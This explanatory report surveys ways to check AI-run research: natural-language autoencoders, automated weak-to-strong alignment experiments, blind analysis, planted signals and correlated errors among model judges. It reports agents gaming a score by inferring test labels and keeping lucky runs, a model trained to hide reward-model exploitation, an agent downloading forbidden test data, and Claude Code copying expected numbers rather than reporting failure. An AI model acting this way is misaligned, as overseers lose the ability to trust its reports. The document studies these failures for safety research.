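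In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions one at a time and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of them. The other changes resemble changes in a null space, because the score does not distinguish the original claim from the changed one. The true share is probably higher than 2%, since the test often missed information that the activation was known to contain.

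Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories with known facts. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which the reconstruction depended on false words. To expose the code, Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Independent references protect cryo-EM half-maps for a similar reason.

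Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is evidence against a code in the exact wording, but a code made of false statements could survive these changes because the statements would keep their meaning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation. A passport number can likewise identify a person without describing them. The comparison with imaging holds in this respect, but the autoencoder is in a weaker position because its forward model can adapt to the verbalizer's errors.

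### Changing the model to test a description

The comparison fails where researchers can experiment on the object they are studying. A researcher can alter a model's activation and run the model again, whereas astronomers cannot alter M87 to see whether its ring changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead.

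The added activation might just have promoted the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions showed a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activation to match, odd numbers became much more common. A random change had less effect. This suggests that the model was using the information about the reward that the description reported. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not recur when the researchers ran the model through its public interface. An intervention tests only the edited claim, so the rest of the description could still be false.

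### Models with known secrets

Researchers can also create ground truth by training a secret into a model. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, so it could not already know the secret. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. This is evidence that the oracle used information in the activations, but an auditor who did not know the word could not easily tell the correct answers from the 79% that were wrong.

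Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. AI agents using the autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the trained model, so its descriptions may have drawn on its own memory of the study. This hardly matters for an audit, because the memory came from the model under investigation, but it matters more if someone cites a description as evidence of what the model was processing at a particular moment.

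In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) include a text-only control like the one Li's group used. They asked Qwen3-8B when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. The descriptions therefore contained information the model could not report when asked directly. The clues were also in the text, because the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

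They also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If it got the last question wrong, the researchers asked again without the mark. A changed answer showed that the mark had misled it. A judge then tried to tell from the description alone whether the mark had misled the model. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, perhaps because activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

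To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for statements that a judge could verify against the text. Adding it for the last 50 rounds made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague, much as a network trained on squared error blurs details it cannot resolve. They also found that as training continued, the reconstruction improved but the ability to identify when a book was written and to name a plausible method behind a mathematical answer declined. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

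## Automated alignment research: scores that did not carry over

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents did the research themselves, on a problem with a numerical score. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. But the best method scored lower on other tasks, and one of the agents' ideas showed no clear gain when tried on a commercial model.

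### Weak-to-strong supervision

Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what might happen when they can't, for example because a model has written a million lines of very complicated code. They used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor:

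1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the teacher's level towards the ceiling:

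PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chat replies. The teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it may already have learned most of what the task requires and need the teacher's labels only to identify the task. When Burns and colleagues used a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4 on language tasks, they typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. They recovered nearly 80% with a method that made the student more confident in its own predictions.

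Calculating PGR requires correct labels, which would be missing for work that people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues also warn that weak models may make different mistakes than human supervisors do. Even a PGR of 1 would therefore not show that people can supervise a model much more capable than they are.

### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and student were open Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. The agents devised methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They sent predictions for the test questions to a server, which returned a PGR.

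Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000. If the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 80%, these scores would correspond to student accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the agents. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. At eight hours a day, the two people would also have worked only 112 hours in a week.

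The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could choose methods that happened to suit the test questions. If a single method's PGR varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 100 runs would score about 0.10 above the average, even though the method had not improved. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Tests on data the agents had not tuned to are therefore better evidence than the 0.97 score.

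### Higher scores without a solution

The agents sometimes raised the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding questions, an agent was supposed to predict whether a program was correct but ran the programs instead. Others kept the luckiest of many training runs or used the server's scores to work out some of the test labels. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

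The scores did not expose these shortcuts, and neither did tests on harder questions, because the same patterns held there. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified such entries, and recommends that people inspect the agents' methods as well as their results. The team had chosen the chat preferences dataset for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit.

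### Other tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

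The team also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method was tested in production. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect vanished in production. But Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as a method with a PGR of 0.78. If they are right, nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

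The method they tested corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's preferences. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 60% of the time, but the strong model gives reply B an 80% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is 27%, so the label changes to B. If the strong model gives B a 52% chance, A still has a 58% chance and the label stays the same. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels usefully.

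Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out those preferences well, because they asked for a one-letter answer with no reasoning first. The approach may therefore still work on large models, but the trial shows that a method can depend on a property of the original models and data that may be absent elsewhere.

### How this differs from an invented detail

When a generative prior adds a vessel to an MRI scan, no measurement supports the vessel. The 0.97, by contrast, was a real measurement. The server got it by comparing the student's predictions with real labels, and an auditor would find it in the log.

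The score measured how well a method worked with one pair of models on one set of chat preferences, after many attempts on the same test questions. People cared about the broader claim that the agents had found a good way for weak supervisors to train strong models. Repeating the original experiment could not establish that claim, because it would use the same models and data.

Selecting lucky runs is closer to the imaging cases. An agent that keeps only its luckiest runs can produce a false improvement from real scores, just as a particle picker produces a false structure from real recordings when it keeps only the noise that resembles its template.

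### The August follow-up on ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

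Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (trained − untrained) / (perfect − untrained)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 50%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores 0.

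| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
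| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |

The design closed some of the earlier loopholes. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so they could not work out labels by changing one answer at a time. They had to describe each method before seeing its results, and a model judge checked the description against the code. A separate check of the agents' full records found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported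 method, but nobody knows how many attempts the check missed.

The researchers then tested the methods on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the top method did better than no training. Some of these benchmarks were very similar to the originals. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, used other games from the same collection. The gains also persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

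Petri, an automated auditing tool, tested the methods in a setting less like the benchmarks. One model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a model judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The agents' methods improved the ratings for almost every failure and conversation length. In three-turn conversations, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, closing 86% of the gap to a perfect 1. The rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, closing 28% of the gap, although the same method had closed 82% on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner, so the later benchmark gains brought no measurable benefit there.

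These tests were independent of the agents' tuning, but the research team ran all of them itself. They are better evidence than the first study had because they cover more failures, more models and a type of test the agents had not tuned to.

Chen and colleagues also had agents tune a method on a narrower target, a single prompt-injection benchmark, where it closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that training had made the model worse. In a similar test on jailbreaks, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on the other teams' benchmarks.

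The methods also had drawbacks. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions, but the tests had so few questions that a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count as damage. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The first version's abstract said that the methods preserved general capability. Another version, with the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says that they "largely" preserved it.

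For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, but the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, its best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, but Sonnet 5 had optimised directly for that audit score. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive training on other tasks.

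### Whether alignment research can be graded

Wen and colleagues argue that automated research is already practical for problems with a gradable outcome. Agents can try many ideas cheaply, which leaves people more time for vaguer problems. People would then mainly design tests that agents can optimise without overfitting. Wen and colleagues also hope that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents on work that nobody can grade directly. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", and does not claim that the agents are general-purpose alignment scientists.

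Much alignment work is less suitable for automation. Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, and Carlsmith includes better weak-to-strong generalization here. Ordinary experimental science is harder to grade, but new experiments can correct mistakes. In conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or judging an overall argument that a system is safe, people mostly have to think and argue, and they often still disagree.

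Carlsmith still thinks automating alignment research has a real chance of success. Agents could do a lot of experimental work first, including testing better ways to evaluate conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even agents with no intention to deceive could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests and judge what the results mean. Training agents to win human approval also tends to leave the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

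Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three will miss it only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they all fail under the same conditions. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to have more of these shared errors, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model.

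Chen and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that they judged their agents' methods on benchmarks chosen in advance, not by open-ended human judgement. But the prompt-injection experiment shows how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks, and they found it hard to predict which ones would produce methods that generalize. A hidden benchmark can expose a poor choice, but only if researchers already know how to measure the failure.

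## Which safeguards carry over to research run by AI

A check can expose an invented detail only if it uses information from a different source than the detail. In the imaging cases, that information came from raw data, a ground truth, an independent second analysis, a different prior or a new experiment. Some of these are easier to get in AI-run research than in microscopy, and others are harder. Blind analysis, secretly planted signals, a statistical correction for model-generated data and computer-checked proof are general safeguards that can also help.

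### What the imaging safeguards need

Raw data can show that a claim is false. A missing peak at 17.9° counted against one of the A-Lab's structures, and a log showing nine seeds refutes a paper that reports ten. This safeguard often works better for research agents than for instruments, because a computer can log every step of a computational study. But someone has to compare the report with the record, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that agents rarely do this on their own.

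The organisers of the fastMRI contest could check results against the complete scans, and brain-decoding researchers could check theirs against the pictures they had chosen. An agent working on an open question has no such ground truth. Alignment researchers can create it by training a secret into a model, but a planted secret may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

A second analysis catches a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. The half-map test fails when both halves share a reference, and the Event Horizon Telescope's separate imaging teams shared data and expectations. Language models share a great deal of training text, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

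Some of the strongest evidence in the earlier cases came from new experiments, such as the 2018 observations of M87. An agent in a computational field can often run a new experiment within hours, but a biological experiment may take months. Alignment researchers can alter a model and run it again, but they cannot experiment on a more capable model that nobody has built yet.

Changing the prior, as Feng and colleagues did for M87, is harder with language models, because few groups can retrain a large one on different data. An easier substitute is to hide the cue that prompts the model to recall its training data. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave Claude tables describing 100 genes and asked it to pick the 20 best cancer drug targets from the data alone. A separate session received the same tables with codes instead of gene names. Across four cancers, 16% of the picks changed on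 average. In colorectal cancer, the gene KRAS ranked first under its name and fifth under a code. When the name was visible, the model justified its choice by citing existing drugs that the table did not mention.

Some of the changes may be ordinary variation, since *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two AI agents can reach different conclusions from the same task and data. But well-known genes tended to rank higher when the model could see their names, which random variation would not explain. Hiding the names did not make the lists better or worse at including approved drug targets. The comparison shows how much of an apparent data analysis depended on the model's memory.

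### Blind analysis

In *blind analysis*, researchers settle their method before they see its result. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for its wider use in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. As Stanford University (2015) explains in an interview with MacCoun, a computer hides the true result by adding noise or a systematic shift, or by scrambling the labels. The researchers then decide which data to exclude and which corrections to make, without knowing whether a choice favours their hypothesis. They can do more analysis after seeing the result, but they must report it as "post-blind".

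UBC's lecture slides *Blind Analyses* describe an early example of blind analysis, Frank Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. The formula included an angle in the apparatus, for which Dunnington used a nominal value of 340° throughout the analysis. He measured the true angle only after finishing, so until then he could not tell whether a correction moved the answer towards the expected value.

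AI agents also need results hidden from them while they choose an analysis, so that they cannot select one by its outcome. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents the same data and question but assigned them opposing beliefs. The agents tried several analyses and tended to choose a final one that matched their assigned belief. Their reported conclusions differed and were often opposite. Many of the reports still passed a methodological review, because a reviewer who sees only the chosen analysis cannot tell how it was chosen.

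Blinding requires at least two parties, one to hide the data and another to plan the analysis, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out. An agent running a whole study alone would play both roles. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a procedure in which agents work first with simulated data, then with a random 10% of the sensitive data. A person must approve access to the full dataset. The agents' instructions forbid them to look at it earlier, but instructions alone are weak protection, as DiscoveryAgent showed when it downloaded forbidden test data.

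Blind analysis prevents an agent from choosing analyses by their results, but it does not replace a check of the logs. A blinded agent can still remember a published value and steer towards it, or report "ten seeds" out of habit, regardless of how many it ran.

### Secretly planted signals

Researchers can test a whole investigation by secretly adding a signal whose properties only a few people know. LIGO, an American gravitational-wave observatory, did this with its European partner Virgo during observations that ended in October 2010. A few members were allowed to insert fake signals, and their colleagues knew this could happen but not whether or when it would.

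On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a fake signal that looked like two very dense objects spiralling into each other. The teams estimated that noise alone would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection of gravitational waves and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They learned that the signal was fake only when they opened a sealed envelope in March 2011.

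The test covered the committees and the final vote as well as the software. It also showed that planted signals need checking. The signal was meant to come from a black hole and a neutron star, but the teams concluded that it looked like two black holes and located it in the wrong part of the sky. Both discrepancies came from bugs in the program that created the fake signal, and the analysis recovered the right values once the teams accounted for those bugs.

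One success is weak evidence of how often a method works, because a team that misses half of all signals would still find a single planted signal half the time. If a team finds 20 out of 20 planted signals, its true detection rate is probably above 86%, because a lower rate would produce 20 successes less than 5% of the time.

Automated research makes such repetition practical. In *HEP-Ex-Bench*, Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write analysis programs for particle physics using one public set of simulated data. They froze each program and ran it on 10 to 40 hidden datasets with different planted values. An agent that reports the Higgs boson's mass from memory as 125 GeV is wrong on a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV. Some datasets may contain no signal, which tests for false discoveries.

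Their score also penalises false confidence. If the program reports x ± σ and the planted value is t, the penalty compared with an expert analysis with error bar σ_ref is

ln(σ / σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1), where z = (x − t) / σ

Suppose an agent's values are as accurate as the expert's, with an average z² of 1. If the agent halves its error bars without improving the values, the first term falls by 0.69, but the second rises by 1.5 because the average z² goes from 1 to 4. Overstating its precision therefore gives the agent a worse score.

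Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert reference's final score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. The agents' error bars were too small far more often than too large. All the data came from simulations of one experiment, so a good score would not guarantee success with effects the simulations omit.

Planted-error audits apply the same idea to papers. In alignment research, the planted case may not resemble the real one, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. LIGO's scientists also suspected a test, but they agreed to act as if the signal were real, and alignment researchers cannot assume that a model will do the same.

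### Correcting model-made data with a measured sample

A research project may use a model to label thousands of items that people have no time to check. Treating those labels as measurements would count the model's errors as evidence. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct an average of such labels using a small sample of items with measured answers.

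Suppose a model f makes predictions for N items without measured answers. For a further n items, researchers have both the prediction f(Xᵢ) and the measured answer Yᵢ. The corrected average is

θ̂ = (average of f over the N items) − (average of f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ over the n items)

The second term estimates the model's bias. The 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(s²_error / n + s²_f / N)

where s²_error is the variance of the prediction error f − Y and s²_f is the variance of the predictions.

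For example, suppose a model judge checks 10,000 claims in agents' papers and flags 21% as unsupported. People check another 400 claims, chosen at random from the same papers, and find 120 unsupported. The judge catches 72 of these, misses 48 and wrongly flags eight others. It therefore flags 20% of the sample when the true share is 30%, so its bias is −10 points. The corrected estimate is

21% − (−10%) = 31%

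with a margin of 3.6 points. The judge's labels alone would have given 21% with a margin of only 0.8 points, which is precise and probably wrong. The 400 human checks alone would have given 30% with a margin of 4.5 points. To reach a margin of 3.6 points without the judge, people would have needed to check about 615 claims.

The method works with any model, however biased, as long as the measured sample represents the rest. If people check only the easy claims, the correction will be wrong. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the predictions by an adjustable weight. With a suitable weight, a poor model need not make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

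The correction applies to averages, so it cannot identify which claims are unsupported. It also requires measured answers, which are missing in alignment research when people cannot judge a model's work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of measured answers needed by more than half.

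### Computer-checked proof

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms and results already accepted. A mathematician or a model can guess the next step from experience, but the guess does not become part of the proof until the checker accepts it. The checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it does not need to be independent of the author in the way a human reviewer does.

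Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, shows why proof checkers are useful. Hales announced the proof in 1998, but it relied on such long computer calculations that the referees could not fully certify it. He and a large team rewrote it for proof checkers and finished in 2014.

A proof checker tests whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what the paper claims. Suppose an agent claims to have proved that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, so the statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Readers should also check that the agent has not added an axiom that assumes the conclusion.

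Few scientific claims can be formally proved. A proof can show that a calculation follows from a model of a catalyst, but not that the catalyst behaves like the model. Alignment researchers also lack an agreed formal definition of properties such as honesty. Other kinds of automatic checking apply to more claims than proof does. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) concludes that highly autonomous research is currently more credible where its outputs are structured, executable and quick to verify.

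### Where the conditions hold

The table compares AI-run research in general with alignment research. The entries for alignment assume that AI agents do much of the work.

| Safeguard | Condition | AI-run research | Alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check against raw data | A complete record that the agent cannot alter | Usually possible for computational work | Possible for experiments, but logs may not show a model's reasons |
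| Ground truth | Correct answers from an independent source | Available for simulations and solved problems, rarely for new ones | Available for planted secrets and gradable tasks, missing for work people cannot judge |
| Independent second analysis | Errors that differ from those of the first | Partly met, because models share errors | Often weaker, because the researcher, judge and subject may be related models |
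| Changed prior | Assumptions that really differ | Partly met by hiding names or changing models | Partly met by the same methods |
| New experiment | Access to the thing under study | Fast in computing, slow in many laboratories | Met for existing models, not for future ones |
| Blind analysis | Someone else controls access to the result | Met if the system blocks access | Met for hidden benchmarks |
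| Planted signals | Realistic fakes that the analyst cannot recognise | Met where good simulations exist | Doubtful if models recognise tests |
| Prediction-powered inference | A representative sample with measured answers | Met where people can measure the answer | Not met for work people cannot judge |
| Computer-checked proof | A formal statement that matches the claim | Met in mathematics and parts of software | Rarely met |

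### How shared errors weaken a panel of reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each miss a fabrication 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Now suppose that 15% of fabrications fall into a common blind spot, where every reviewer misses them. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so the other five points come from the remaining 85% of fabrications. A reviewer misses 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%, of those. The chance that all three miss a fabrication is then

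0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 15%

This is about 19 times the figure for independent reviewers. Ten reviewers with this blind spot would still all miss 15% of fabrications, compared with about one in ten million for ten independent reviewers.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

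Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, only slightly more often than its best member, at 71.8%. People's errors also overlap, but less, and the human annotators' votes were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes.

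Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used simple classifiers to read 15 open models' judgements of short claims from their activations. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The formula they use shows why:

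both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Using a different model family reduces ρ, but a less accurate model can cancel the benefit through its higher error rate. Reading activations instead of text did not make the errors more independent.

The next table applies measured correlations to the three-reviewer example. Each reviewer's miss rate stays at 20%, and the calculation assumes that a single shared blind spot causes all the correlation.

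| Case | Correlation | Missed by all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.8% |
| Different families, as measured by Gorbett and colleagues | 0.26 | 6.4% |
| Nine judges, as measured by Kohli | 0.39 | 9.0% |
| Blind spot covering 15% of fabrications | 0.71 | 15% |

The measured correlations come from short claims and sentence pairs, and most of the models are now old, so the middle rows are illustrations. They don't show how often today's models would miss the same fabricated experiment, but they do suggest that a panel of three models gives much less protection than multiplying the models' error rates would imply.

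Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error, just as a data-consistency check misses an error in the null space.

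Different kinds of checkers may share fewer errors. In Dong's audits, an ordinary program and a language model missed different faults in the data. Replacing one of three language-model reviewers with a program that traces numbers back to the logs could therefore help more than adding a fourth.

### Cheap records, reruns and replications

AI also makes some safeguards practical that human science rarely managed, such as reproducing published results. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), reproducing 110 social science papers from their original data took 347 researchers, and a project to repeat 100 psychology studies took more than five years. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave Claude Code the data and code from 54 papers. It completed 93.4% of 221 tasks correctly and got every task right for 78% of the papers. The team had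 chosen results that people could reproduce, apart from a few deliberately impossible tasks, so these figures measure the agent's ability and not the reliability of social science.

*AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that an agent reduced researchers' effort by a factor of four to six, for about $34 in model fees. In its case studies, the agent needed an expert's help with stages that relied on improvised scripts, which shows the value of tidy records.

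An agent can keep better records than most people. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that commits its plans before the experiments and adds to its records without overwriting them. Its reported numbers, tables and figures can all be regenerated with a single command, without calling an AI model. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) links notebook entries using digital fingerprints that reveal later changes. A matching fingerprint proves only that an entry has not changed since the system recorded it, so an entry that was false from the start would also match.

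An automatic check could compare every number in an agent's paper with the logs before publication, which would address many of the failures in these papers. Human laboratories seldom allow such a check. Misreporting could therefore become less of a concern in AI-run research than in ordinary research, provided that the system keeps the logs outside the agent's control and someone uses them.

Rerunning an analysis is less useful when the original data or method is wrong. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) distinguishes between reproducing a result with the original data and replicating it with new data. An agent could repeatedly reproduce an analysis of a false vessel in an MRI image without detecting the error. Repeating a study with the same model reduces random variation but does not remove errors caused by the model's prior.

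An AI that reruns a study to check it can invent evidence of its own. Alizadeh and colleagues' tests of Claude Code included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code recognised all of them when it had only the research files. When the researchers also supplied the published paper, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% (19 correct answers in 30 attempts). It tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that it could not reproduce the result. Withholding the paper, a simple form of blinding, avoided the problem.

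Selective reporting also becomes easier when an agent can run analyses quickly. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes sessions in which an agent suggested removing readings from days with unfavourable results. The time each comparison took used to limit how many an analyst could try. If there is no real effect and an agent runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

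Because AI agents can run analyses at low cost, researchers can report all the reasonable analyses instead of one. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a project in which 164 finance research teams tested six hypotheses on the same data. The variation between teams' results was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. That project needed hundreds of people, whereas the paper's own study used 150 Claude Code agents to test six hypotheses about market quality. The paper proposes using agents to make such comparisons routine. The spread in results would show how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, although agents running the same model may leave out reasonable choices that people would make.

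A report of research run by AI agents is trustworthy only if readers know how many analyses the agents ran. Complete logs can show this, but a researcher could still run unlogged trials before the official study. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, does not rule out these trials, because researchers can try many prompts on the model before they register. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a plan to run the study on the next language model to be released, since nobody can yet have tuned an analysis to its answers.
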